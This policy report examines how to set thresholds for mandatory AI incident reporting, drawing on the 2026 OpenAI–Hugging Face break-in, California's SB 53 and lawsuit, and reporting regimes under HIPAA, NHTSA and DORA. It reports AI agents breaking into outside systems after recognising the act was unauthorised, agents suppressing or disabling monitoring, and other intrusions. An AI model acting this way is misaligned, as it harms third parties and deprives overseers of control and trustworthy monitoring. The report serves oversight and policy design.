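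### Whether OpenAI lost control

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, disputes that the agents went rogue. In her view, OpenAI neglected basic engineering that could have prevented the attack. She calls talk of the models' autonomy or intent a "convenient framing" that lets the company avoid responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable.

METR found that agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. This counts against part of Fortune's (2026) earlier account, published in July, that the models were just completing a task and might not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI's account quotes one agent's written reasoning: "This is arguably unauthorized." Such text is weak evidence that a model intends anything in the human sense, but it shows that the instructions did not clearly include attacking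 Hugging Face. KQED wrote that the models were told to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

Khlaaf is mainly arguing about who was responsible for the attack, but OpenAI can be fully responsible for it and also have failed to contain it.

The dispute makes no difference under SB 53, because nobody was hurt. It matters more under NIST's voluntary practices, which cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits. METR's evidence suggests that the attack would qualify. A reporting trigger based on unauthorised access would require a report regardless of whether the agents had misunderstood their task, ignored it or pursued it too far.

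### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. His office had opened an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Neither claim is directly for failing to report an incident under SB 53.

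The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both numbers are right, it had not disclosed at least 53. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents".

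These are still allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and the count depends on what OpenAI meant by losing control. The company's spokesperson told CBS News that all the big AI developers had found the same problem and that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI.

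The complaint also disputes how OpenAI found out about the attack. It alleges that OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face, whereas in its August account OpenAI credited its own monitoring. The difference would matter under any law whose reporting deadline runs from discovery.

Another allegation comes closer to meeting SB 53's deception clause. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this in ordinary internal work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether that deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

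Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but the court could count violations differently. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

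### Six cases and six tests

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the tests had been set up wrongly and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's intrusions either.

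The table compares these cases with Anthropic's visa applications, the Grok images and OpenAI's estimate of users at risk. The capability column shows whether each event depended on an ability that large developers commonly set thresholds for, such as hacking or help with biological weapons.

| Case | Above 10^26 operations? | Capability threshold relevant? | Realised harm? | Many public users? | Reached outside systems? | Near miss? |
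|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Likely | Yes | Yes, but no known injury | No | Yes | Yes, from late May |
| Australian government websites (alleged) | Likely | Unclear | Data access, no known injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Likely | Yes | Yes, but no known injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's visa applications | Likely | No | Minor | No | Yes | Arguably |
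| Grok's sexual images | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT users at risk | Likely | No | Some; the estimate counts warning signs | Yes | No | No |

The compute entries are inferences from the size of recent models. They hardly separate the cases, as defenders of compute thresholds would expect from a first filter. In the Hugging Face case, the problem with SB 53 was probably its reporting trigger, which requires death or injury, and not its scope threshold of 10^26 operations. Halving or doubling that threshold would not have changed the trigger. But the table is not evidence that compute thresholds work well in general, because all six cases involve large developers that attract investigators and journalists. A small system like the Dutch benefits model would fall below the compute threshold.

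The two measures of exposure give opposite answers in every row, so a law that relies on only one of them will miss some of these incidents. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a threshold based on user numbers would miss it. A threshold based on reach into outside systems would cover that model but miss Grok and ChatGPT, which harmed people through ordinary use.

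In the case of the visa applications, Anthropic's model reached an outside system without breaking in. It found a real government form on a public website and filled it in, as any visitor could. The model might exceed a capability threshold for hacking, which would bring its developer within the law, but the incident didn't involve hacking. A reporting trigger limited to security breaches would therefore not cover it.

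Grok's entry for realised harm is a clear yes, but no single image would cross California's threshold. One non-consensual sexual image might score 2 or 3 on Gomez and colleagues' severity scale. According to figures they quote, users made about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak, and a full day at that rate would produce about 160,000.

SB 53 would not cover these images even if they were counted together, because sexual humiliation does not count as death, serious injury or property damage. The EU's rule on fundamental rights might cover even one image, but only if the developer could recognise the breach. Gomez and colleagues would rate the harm as more severe when the victims are especially vulnerable, such as children.

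Grok's compute entry is unclear because the images may not have come from Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a language model, was trained with well over 10^26 operations, but an image-generation feature produced the images. If that feature used a separate, smaller model, the incident could have involved no frontier model, in which case SB 53 would not apply even if the company is a frontier developer.

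Some of the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users in OpenAI's weekly estimate may already have been harmed, and the situation has not ended, so it is not a near miss. The estimate also doesn't count injuries, and OpenAI can't tell from it which users would have been just as ill without ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues cite hospitalisations and deaths, but the estimate can't establish how many of them a chatbot caused.

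Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two companies measured overlapping but different things, so a regulator can't use the figures to decide whose chatbot is safer.

Some states have sued without waiting for better figures. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. These lawsuits could reveal internal records about the harm, but only from the company being sued and only after people say they have been hurt.

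## How low to set the threshold

A lower reporting threshold would have covered several of these incidents, but it would also have led to reports from which nobody would have learned anything. This trade-off arises whether the threshold is based on casualties, users or intrusions.

### A rule for deciding

A regulator should require a report of some type of event when:

**chance that the report reveals a preventable serious failure × value of learning about it > cost of making and reading the report**

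Suppose a company spends $4,000 of staff time writing a report and the regulator spends $2,000 reading it. The report is worth requiring if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing a serious failure in time to prevent $30 million of damage.

Only new information counts towards that chance. If ten companies report the same cloud outage, the tenth report takes as much work as the others but reveals much less. Once the regulator's staff are fully occupied, reading an extra report also takes time away from another, and a report that nobody reads can't reveal anything, however serious the event.

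### When severity has a heavy tail

The number of extra reports depends on how common small events are compared with large ones. In many kinds of disaster, severity has a "heavy tail", meaning that very large events are rare but not nearly as rare as a bell curve would predict. A simple model is:

**number of events with at least s casualties = number with at least 1 casualty ÷ s^a**

The exponent a sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1, halving the threshold doubles the number of reports, and lowering it from 50 casualties (roughly California's line for a catastrophe) to one produces 50 times as many.

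Suppose a threshold of 50 casualties produces two reports a year, and each report costs $6,000 as before. The last column shows how often the extra reports would have to reveal a $30 million preventable failure to pay for themselves.

| Exponent | Reports a year at 50 casualties | Reports a year at 1 casualty | Extra cost a year | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | $73,000 | Once in 412 years |
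| 1 | 2 | 100 | $588,000 | Once in 51 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 707 | $4.2 million | Once in 7 years |
| 2 | 2 | 5,000 | $30 million | Once a year |

With an exponent of 1 or less, a low threshold is a sensible precaution because it adds relatively little work. With an exponent of 2, the regulator needs a good reason to think that small events reveal the causes of large ones before setting a low threshold. But small events also do more of the total damage when the exponent is high. At an exponent of 1, events with 1 to 50 casualties hurt as many people in total as events with 50 to 2,500. At 1.5, the smaller events hurt about seven times as many people as the larger ones.

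Nobody knows the exponent for AI incidents, and a regulator that receives reports only of incidents with more than 50 casualties will have very little data to estimate it with.

### Why a year without reports says little

Politicians may take an absence of reports as evidence that AI is safe. Suppose an incident has the same small chance, r, of happening in each of n independent exposures, such as a year of one developer's operations. The chance of seeing no incidents at all is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n exposures without an incident:

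**95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n**

If 30 developers go a year without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 10% per developer per year, or three incidents a year among them. With 300 developers, the bound would be 1% each, which is still three incidents a year in total. So if an annual summary from California's Office of Emergency Services listed no critical safety incidents, the underlying average could still be as high as three a year. It would take ten years without an incident to lower that bound to 0.3 a year.

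This calculation assumes that developers notice and report every incident. If they reported only one in five, the bound after a year with no reports would be 15 incidents instead of three. Detection is a problem for AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Exposures are also rarely independent, since one faulty update can affect a million users of the same model at once.

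A regulator can learn more from a year without reports if the threshold is lower. If the exponent is 1 and a year passes without an event that hurts anyone, the bound on events with at least 50 casualties is 3/50, or 0.06 a year. A regulator with a threshold of 50 casualties would need 50 years without such an event to reach the same conclusion. This depends on small and large events following the same pattern, which may not be true of AI.

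### Health-data breaches and the number 500

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospitals, insurers and similar organisations must report every breach of unsecured health information to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but the deadline depends on how many people the breach affects. If it affects at least 500, the organisation must report it when it notifies those people, no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It can report smaller breaches once a year.

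HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives these figures for breaches in 2024:

| | Fewer than 500 people | 500 people or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 74,299 | 663 |
| People affected | 340,618 | About 242.9 million |
| Investigations opened | 2 | 663 |

The smaller breaches accounted for 99% of reports but only 0.14% of the people affected. Including them multiplies the number of reports by 113, which implies an exponent of about 0.76 under the simple model above. However, two data points are too few to show that the model fits, and organisations probably overlook many small breaches.

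A single very large breach can make annual totals misleading. For 2022, HHS counted 626 large breaches affecting 41.7 million people. In 2024 there were only 6% more large breaches, but they affected almost six times as many people, about 192 million of them in a single ransomware attack. Without the largest breach in each year, the number of people affected would have risen by about a third.

These figures seem to favor ignoring small breaches, especially since HHS investigates so few of them, but small hacks may be an exception. Small breaches mostly differ in kind from large ones. About 94% of them involved unauthorized access or disclosure, such as a test result sent to the wrong patient or an employee looking up a relative's records, while hacking and similar computer incidents caused 81% of the large ones. A small hack may be a good warning of a ransomware attack, unlike a misdirected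 letter. HHS received 885 reports of small hacking incidents, so a regulator interested in hacking could drop the size limit for that category alone and receive only those extra reports instead of 74,299. An AI regulator could similarly set a low threshold for agents that break into outside systems and a higher one for wrong answers.

### Crashes of automated cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems.

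Previously, companies had to report any such crash that caused property damage. Now a crash without more serious consequences, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment, must be reported only if it probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved no other vehicle, or happened because the automated vehicle hit something. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, gives an example of a crash that no longer has to be reported, in which another car hits an automated one and causes less than $1,000 of damage.

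NHTSA made several other changes at the same time, which it lists in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) and on its website:

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest deadline | 1 day | 5 days |
| Month with no crashes | Company files a report saying so | No report |
| Crash involving several covered companies | Each company reports | Usually one company reports |
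| Estimated work for companies | 31,319 hours a year | 19,208 hours a year |

The estimated work fell by 39%, but part of that drop came from changes other than the $1,000 threshold. NHTSA does not say how many crash reports the threshold removed.

A simple count of crashes would not reveal it either, because the distance driven was rising quickly. NHTSA stopped requiring some minor crash reports halfway through 2025, so part of the fall in crashes per mile that Mengesha and colleagues found may come from the narrower rule rather than safer driving.

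NHTSA's reasons for the change resemble the decision rule. After reading thousands of reports, it concluded that "fender benders" were less likely to lead to useful action. It also rejected a suggestion to add near misses, because of the extra work. It now expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking a company about two hours. That is a small burden compared with a defect that could kill someone. But NHTSA has not published how often minor crashes led it to a defect, so outsiders cannot check whether the new threshold is right. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the new order for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that under-report.

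Starting with a low threshold gave NHTSA evidence for raising it. If it had started with a high one, it would have had no reports of minor crashes to study.

### Europe's first year of DORA reports

Financial firms in the EU have had to report major IT incidents under DORA since January 17, 2025. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), by the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities, counts 3,383 such incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. No comparable figure exists for the whole financial sector before DORA, though banks and payment companies had reported similar incidents since 2018.

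Most of these "major" incidents did little measurable damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none at all, and almost 40% of reports listed a cost of zero. Under DORA's criteria, an incident can count as major if it causes a long interruption and one other effect, even if it affects few clients.

The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms contained the problems well. The threshold could also be too low, or the forms could be wrong. Firms are supposed to count staff time spent on an incident as a cost, so many of the reported costs of zero may be mistakes. One firm applied the criteria differently from others for a long period, which inflated the count for its whole sector.

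Reports of small incidents still had some value when combined. Failures at outside suppliers and other third parties caused 29% of the incidents, and about a third of all incidents had effects across borders. A supplier's weakness might look minor to each bank and become obvious only when many banks report it. But one failure can also generate dozens of reports, so the total overstates the number of separate problems. Sidhu and colleagues list the same issue as unresolved for AI, where repeated failures of one model could count as one incident or many.

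The figures also leave out about 15% of the incidents that firms reported in 2025, because the firms had not sent final reports on them by early February 2026.

### How companies respond to a line

A company near a threshold has reasons unrelated to safety to change its behavior. Under HIPAA, a breach of 500 records brings an investigation and a place on a public list, while a breach of 499 will probably bring neither. HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) implements the law in which Congress required the list. *Coming in under the line when breaches affect less than 500 individuals* (2011), a post on a website that tracks data breaches, warned organizations not to rely on a small breach escaping investigation.

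It is hard to tell how many organisations undercount to stay below 500, because others can honestly report 500 as a placeholder before they have finished counting. According to *ENFORCEMENT How does HHS follow up on reports that 500 were affected*, 53 entries for 2023 gave 500 or 501 as the number affected, and some of those breaches probably affected far more people.

Companies can also delay discovery by investigating slowly, which gains them time if the deadline starts only when they confirm an incident. NHTSA instead starts the deadline when a company receives notice of an alleged crash, including through a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. DORA gives firms four hours to report after they classify an incident as major, but never more than 24 hours after they become aware of it, so postponing the classification gains them little. HIPAA counts a breach as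 discovered once the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence.

None of these rules helps much if a company collects too little data to notice incidents. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them. An AI developer that logs everything its agents do could likewise look worse than one that keeps few records. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would reduce the second developer's advantage, but monitoring costs money and may expose users' private conversations.

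A company that notices an event may classify it as something less serious. HHS's 2009 rule let organisations stay silent about a breach if they judged that it posed no significant risk of harm. *HIPAA Harm Threshold Works, Say Providers* (Dissent, 2010) reported two hospital privacy officers' view that this spared patients many unnecessary notices. But the rule also let organisations judge whether their own mistakes mattered. Since 2013, HHS has presumed that unauthorised access is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. An AI law could similarly presume that an agent's unauthorised access is reportable unless the developer can show that it was harmless.

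The opposite problem is that companies may over-report to protect themselves legally. In the earlier example, a report costs the company $4,000 to write. If the fine for wrongly staying silent is $1 million, the company saves money on average by reporting any event with more than a 0.4% chance of leading to that fine. This is true whether or not the report would teach anyone anything, so a large fine with a vague trigger can produce thousands of useless reports.

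Suppose reporting would also cost the company $500,000 on average in lawsuits and lost customers. It would then save money by staying silent unless the chance of a fine were above about 50%. The same law could therefore produce too many reports of trivial events and too few of embarrassing ones.

### Remedies and what they cost

Confidentiality reduces the harm an embarrassing report does to the company that files it, but it prevents customers and researchers from learning from the report or checking it. For car crashes, NHTSA instead publishes most of each report and lets companies request secrecy for only three items, including the written description of the crash. Publication works better when reporting is mandatory and police or witnesses can reveal a crash that a company leaves out. An AI agent's intrusion may leave no outside witness, so confidentiality is more useful there. But it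 is not enough by itself. According to Wei and Heim, some American railway companies left their industry's confidential reporting program because they thought it was ineffective.

**Limited liability** goes further by stopping courts or regulators from using a report against the company that sent it. If the protection also covered the underlying logs and emails, a company could report an incident mainly to keep evidence from the victims. A narrower rule would protect only the report, leave the logs and emails available to courts, and exclude companies that reported late or lied.

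**Short first reports** let a company give a warning before it understands the cause. Under DORA, firms send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final one within a month after that. The *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) also lets them withdraw an early report by marking it "major incident reclassified as non-major". Firms therefore have less to lose by reporting early as a precaution, though a regulator should check some of the withdrawals.

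The main drawback of a low threshold is the follow-up work. Some organisations are slow to complete their reports, as with the missing final reports under DORA and the placeholder counts of 500 people under HIPAA. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to help national regulators pursue overdue cases. NHTSA expects less follow-up. It estimates that companies will need to update only 4% of their five-day reports on automated driving systems and 9% of those on driver assistance.

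Regulators can also set later deadlines for minor events instead of excluding them. HHS accepts annual reports of small breaches, and NHTSA accepts monthly reports of minor crashes. A developer could send a monthly table of minor AI incidents, and the regulator could read a random sample in detail. That would provide data on how common minor incidents are with much less work than a full report on each, but a warning could go unnoticed in the table for weeks.

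**Penalties for failing to report** only work if someone can detect the failure. NHTSA compares company reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. HHS told its regional offices that they could consider a lack of small-breach reports when comparing an organisation with similar ones, according to *OCR announces initiative to more widely investigate breaches affecting fewer than 500* (2016). A hospital that never reports a misdirected letter may be unusually careful, or it may not be looking for them. Comparing frontier AI developers is harder because there are few of them and their products differ.

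A regulator could instead require companies to state periodically that they have had no reportable incidents, as NHTSA did until 2025. These statements take time and usually contain no news, but they require someone at the company to check. A company that fails to report an incident would also be making a false statement, which is easier to punish.

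## Proposals that combine capability, exposure and near misses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers, California officials and OpenAI called for stronger rules. Most of their proposals would make developers report some events before anyone is hurt. The proposals do much less about systems that need little computing power but affect many people.

### What the proposals would change

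A September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI goes furthest on what should happen after a report. Kara notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had hacked, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. He proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the more serious cases. Developers would have to keep specified data, plan repairs and share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Sharing matters because a regulator can know about a failure while other operators do not, as happened with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

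Kara's seven recommendations add one more threshold, because someone has to decide which near misses are serious enough to investigate. None of them sets a new deadline or changes which developers the law covers.

Kara also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. If outsiders could trace an agent to its developer, a victim could warn that developer at once, and a regulator could match the two companies' reports.

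*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* contains California's proposals. The state's Government Operations Agency published it on November 16, 2026, after taking advice from four outside experts. Governor Newsom had ordered the work in September, asking how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The report recommends wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The shorter deadline would achieve little unless more incidents became reportable, since California did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack.

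It is less clear which companies the new duties would cover. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to baseline standards for all AI companies, while *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) describes duties for major developers of advanced models.

The state could also order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News reports that Cal OES would have to investigate after each such order. If an attack ended before officials heard of it, they would probably not issue an order, so this provision would not require an investigation. Licensed auditors would test models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors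 are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, and the report suggests the state consider assigning auditors itself.

OpenAI's proposal of August 2026 is narrower. In the post quoted by Engadget, the company asked for monitoring of frontier models in training or evaluation, not for reporting. To require reports, legislators would also have to add the conduct it described to SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. The proposal covers only conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It might not cover an agent that wiped a company's files without reading them, and it would not cover Anthropic's visa applications. It also leaves out harm to users of released products such as ChatGPT.

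Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, and they don't propose a competing threshold. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the power to check it. According to the report's summary, California still has to decide how to choose companies and sort incident reports. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.

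| | SB 53 today | GovAI | California's report | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope threshold** | More than 10^26 operations | No new one | All AI companies or only major developers; accounts differ | Frontier models, including those in training |
| **Reporting trigger** | Injury, catastrophe, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Adds near misses and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Wider list of safety incidents | Monitoring for conduct that could breach a third party's security and confidentiality |
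| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No new one | 48 hours | None named |
| **Recipient** | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | No new one | Government agencies | None named |
| **Investigation** | No independent investigation required | Independent, for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | By Cal OES after each shutdown order | None named |

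These proposals deal mainly with single, dramatic failures. Harm that builds up from many small events needs other methods, and Gomez and colleagues suggest two that financial regulators already use.

### Judging related incidents together

The first method is to group incidents that share a root cause and compare their combined harm with the threshold. Gomez and colleagues divide root causes into technical, capability and contextual ones, each with its own time window. A technical cause might be a faulty update, and a capability cause might be a model's skill at imitating voices. DORA groups incidents that share an apparent root cause and have occurred at least twice within six months.

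Suppose a law requires a report when an AI failure causes at least $1 million of damage. A coding agent sometimes misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's backups, at an average cost of $25,000.

| Month | Incidents | Damage in the month | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| February | 15 | $375,000 | $675,000 |
| March | 20 | $500,000 | $1,175,000 |

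No single incident comes close to the $500,000 threshold. If the law adds up related incidents over 90 days, the 40th, in March, triggers a report, but by then 39 customers have already lost their backups. If the total resets each month, it never passes the threshold and nobody files a report. A second trigger based on the number of incidents, such as five with the same cause, would produce a report in January.

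The definition of a root cause matters as much as the window. If "the agent made a mistake" counts as one, a company has to combine almost everything that goes wrong. If the incidents have to involve the same line of code, two failures that come from the same flaw in training are counted separately. A company that wants to avoid reporting will prefer the narrower definition. A company may also not know the cause at first, which is a good reason to copy DORA's word "apparent".

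Often no single company can do the grouping. Suppose five software firms have built products on the same model, and the 47 incidents are spread among them so that no firm sees more than 12 incidents or $300,000 of damage. Only the model's developer or a regulator could find the pattern, and only if the firms describe their failures in comparable ways. Gomez and Machado say in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that grouping across companies needs shared definitions, compatible data formats and agreements to exchange data. Computer security already has something similar in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that lets analysts connect minor observations into one campaign.

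Grouping also reduces paperwork. If one misconfigured server causes 60 near misses, the developer can send one report and update it.

### Reporting a change in the rate

Some harms have no start date and no root cause that a company can fix. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and encourages self-harm in conversations with 5,000 of them each week. A threshold of 50 casualties in a single incident will not cover these conversations, because each involves one person. If every harmful conversation must be reported, the company has to send 5,000 reports a week, or 260,000 a year. If the company instead has to raise an alarm whenever more than 1,000 people a week are affected, it will have to raise one every week.

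Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for such harms. Banks use it for fraud, which they can never eliminate, by measuring normal losses and acting when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The method has three steps:

1. Companies and regulators agree on categories of harm. Bank regulators had to do this before they could compare operational losses between banks.
2. Companies measure the rate of each harm continuously, instead of publishing an occasional study.
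3. Regulators set a band around the normal rate, and a company reports when its rate leaves the band.

In the example, 5,000 people out of 10 million is a rate of 50 per 100,000 users. Suppose a year of data shows that this rate varies randomly from week to week, with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of 3. A band of three standard deviations on either side of 50 runs from 41 to 59.

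| Situation | Weekly users | Measured rate per 100,000 | People counted | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 10 million | 50 | 5,000 | No |
| Faulty update | 10 million | 65 | 6,500 | Yes |
| Broken detector | 10 million | 20 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Growth in users | 14 million | 50 | 7,000 | No |

The band has a lower limit because a sudden fall may mean the company has stopped detecting the harm. The last row shows a weakness of monitoring only the rate. Growth affects more people than the faulty update does, but it requires no report. A regulator could add a second band for the total.

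A change in the rate also helps identify the cause of harm. Gomez and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether the harm in a single conversation would have happened without the AI. But if the rate jumps from 50 to 65 in the week of an update, the update is a likely cause, even though nobody can tell which of the 6,500 people it affected.

A slow rise is harder to detect. If the rate rises by 1 each week, it does not pass 59 until the tenth week. Random variation partly cancels out in a four-week average, so a regulator can give that average a tighter upper limit of 54.5. The average would pass this limit in the seventh week, three weeks sooner.

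Companies could also hide a rise by updating the baseline too often. If the rate grows by 5% each quarter and the company recalculates its normal rate every quarter, the rate stays within the band but is 48% higher after two years. A regulator should keep the original baseline for comparison and set an absolute ceiling. It should also require the company to disclose the baseline, because otherwise 5,000 harmful conversations a week can become normal without anyone outside the company hearing about them.

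False alarms would be manageable. If the random variation follows a bell curve, a weekly rate will fall more than three standard deviations from its average by chance about 0.27% of the time. A regulator that tracked 10 kinds of harm at each of 30 services would therefore get about 42 false alarms a year. Getting good data would be harder. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines, and that most data on conversations belongs to the developers. If regulators don't agree on categories first, each developer will in effect choose its own normal rate.

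### An illustrative three-part rule

The following rule is an illustration made up for this report, and its numbers are invented. None of the organisations above proposed it. A company would have to report if it met either of the first two tests.

1. **Capability:** It is training or has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or one that reaches a specified level of dangerous ability in a standard test.
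2. **Exposure:** It builds or runs a smaller AI system that affects at least 1 million people a year, including people it makes decisions about, or that can spend more than $250,000 an hour without a person's approval.
3. **Observable events:** Within 48 hours of learning of one of these events, it sends a short first report, whether or not anyone was harmed:
   - an AI agent enters an outside system without the owner's permission;
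   - an agent gets out of a closed test environment;
   - an agent disables or falsifies monitoring;
   - someone copies a model's weights without authorisation.

Existing duties to report deaths and injuries would continue. Like the Seveso directive, the rule uses one test to decide who is covered and another to decide what they must report. The exposure test covers small systems with wide reach or powerful permissions. Researchers at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab also wanted New York to cover such systems.

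Suppose a frontier developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. During one month of closed testing, agents in 60 separate runs reach the internet through the same misconfigured server and download a free programming library. In another run, an agent uses a password it found to log in to a stranger's computer. The rule covers all 61 events, including the break-in, which matters most. But if each report costs the company and the regulator a combined $6,000, as in the earlier example, reporting the 60 harmless downloads costs $360,000 and may delay attention to the break-in. Grouping the events by root cause would reduce the 61 reports to two.

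A government agency uses a small statistical model to check 1.5 million benefit claims a year for fraud. An update raises the share of innocent people it flags from 2% to 5% in one ethnic group of 200,000, while the rate for everyone else stays at 2%. This leads to 6,000 more mistaken flags a year. The rule covers the agency because of its exposure, but doesn't require it to report anything because no AI agent has broken into anything or escaped.

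Tolerance-based monitoring would help only if the agency measured each group separately, because the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.4% and would stay within a tolerance band of 1.5% to 2.5%. The agency also may not know which flags were mistaken until people appeal. Gomez and Machado suggest defining measurable stand-ins for hard legal tests before incidents occur. The rate of successful appeals in each group could be one such stand-in.

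**A worm built on an open model.** A five-person company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and lets anyone download it. A criminal uses it on his own machines to run a worm that spreads to several hospitals. The company is below the compute threshold, may not have paid for the test that would show a dangerous ability, and doesn't know how many people use the model. Lowering the compute threshold would bring the company into scope, but it still couldn't report an attack it can't see. A hospital or its security firm could see the attack, and the law could require them to report it.

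### Complexity and duplicate reports

A rule that combines capability, exposure and near misses leaves more room for legal dispute than a rule with only one of these parts. The extra work is small for a frontier developer, which knows it is covered and needs only the list of events to report. Companies near the exposure thresholds face more uncertainty. For example, it may be unclear whether a model "affects" a job applicant when it ranks her application but a manager ignores the ranking. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty, though not eliminate it, by publishing worked examples.

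Large developers are more likely to complain about duplicate reports. If a Californian company's agent broke into a German firm, the company might have to tell California within 48 hours under the new proposal, New York within 72 hours and the EU's AI Office within five days. It might also send a voluntary report to the federal government. Illinois has a law similar to California's, according to Jefferson Public Radio. At $4,000 each, four reports would cost the company $16,000, which is little for a frontier developer. Staff time is scarcer than money, because the engineers who have to explain the attack are also trying to stop it.

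A common first form would solve much of this. It could record when the event happened, which system was involved, whose agent it was and whether the danger was continuing. Each authority could then ask for the further details its own law requires. The existing state laws let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead, but the developer would still have to file the European report.

### Small and open-source developers

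The compute test exempts most small companies, but an exposure test would cover some of them. A start-up with ten employees could build a payment agent that exceeds the spending limit. Writing an occasional report would cost it little compared with keeping logs and having someone on call to read them. That expense is easier to justify for a payment agent, whose mistakes can empty a customer's account, than for a popular recipe app. A regulator could give small companies a standard logging tool and waive fines for a first late report, while still requiring them to report.

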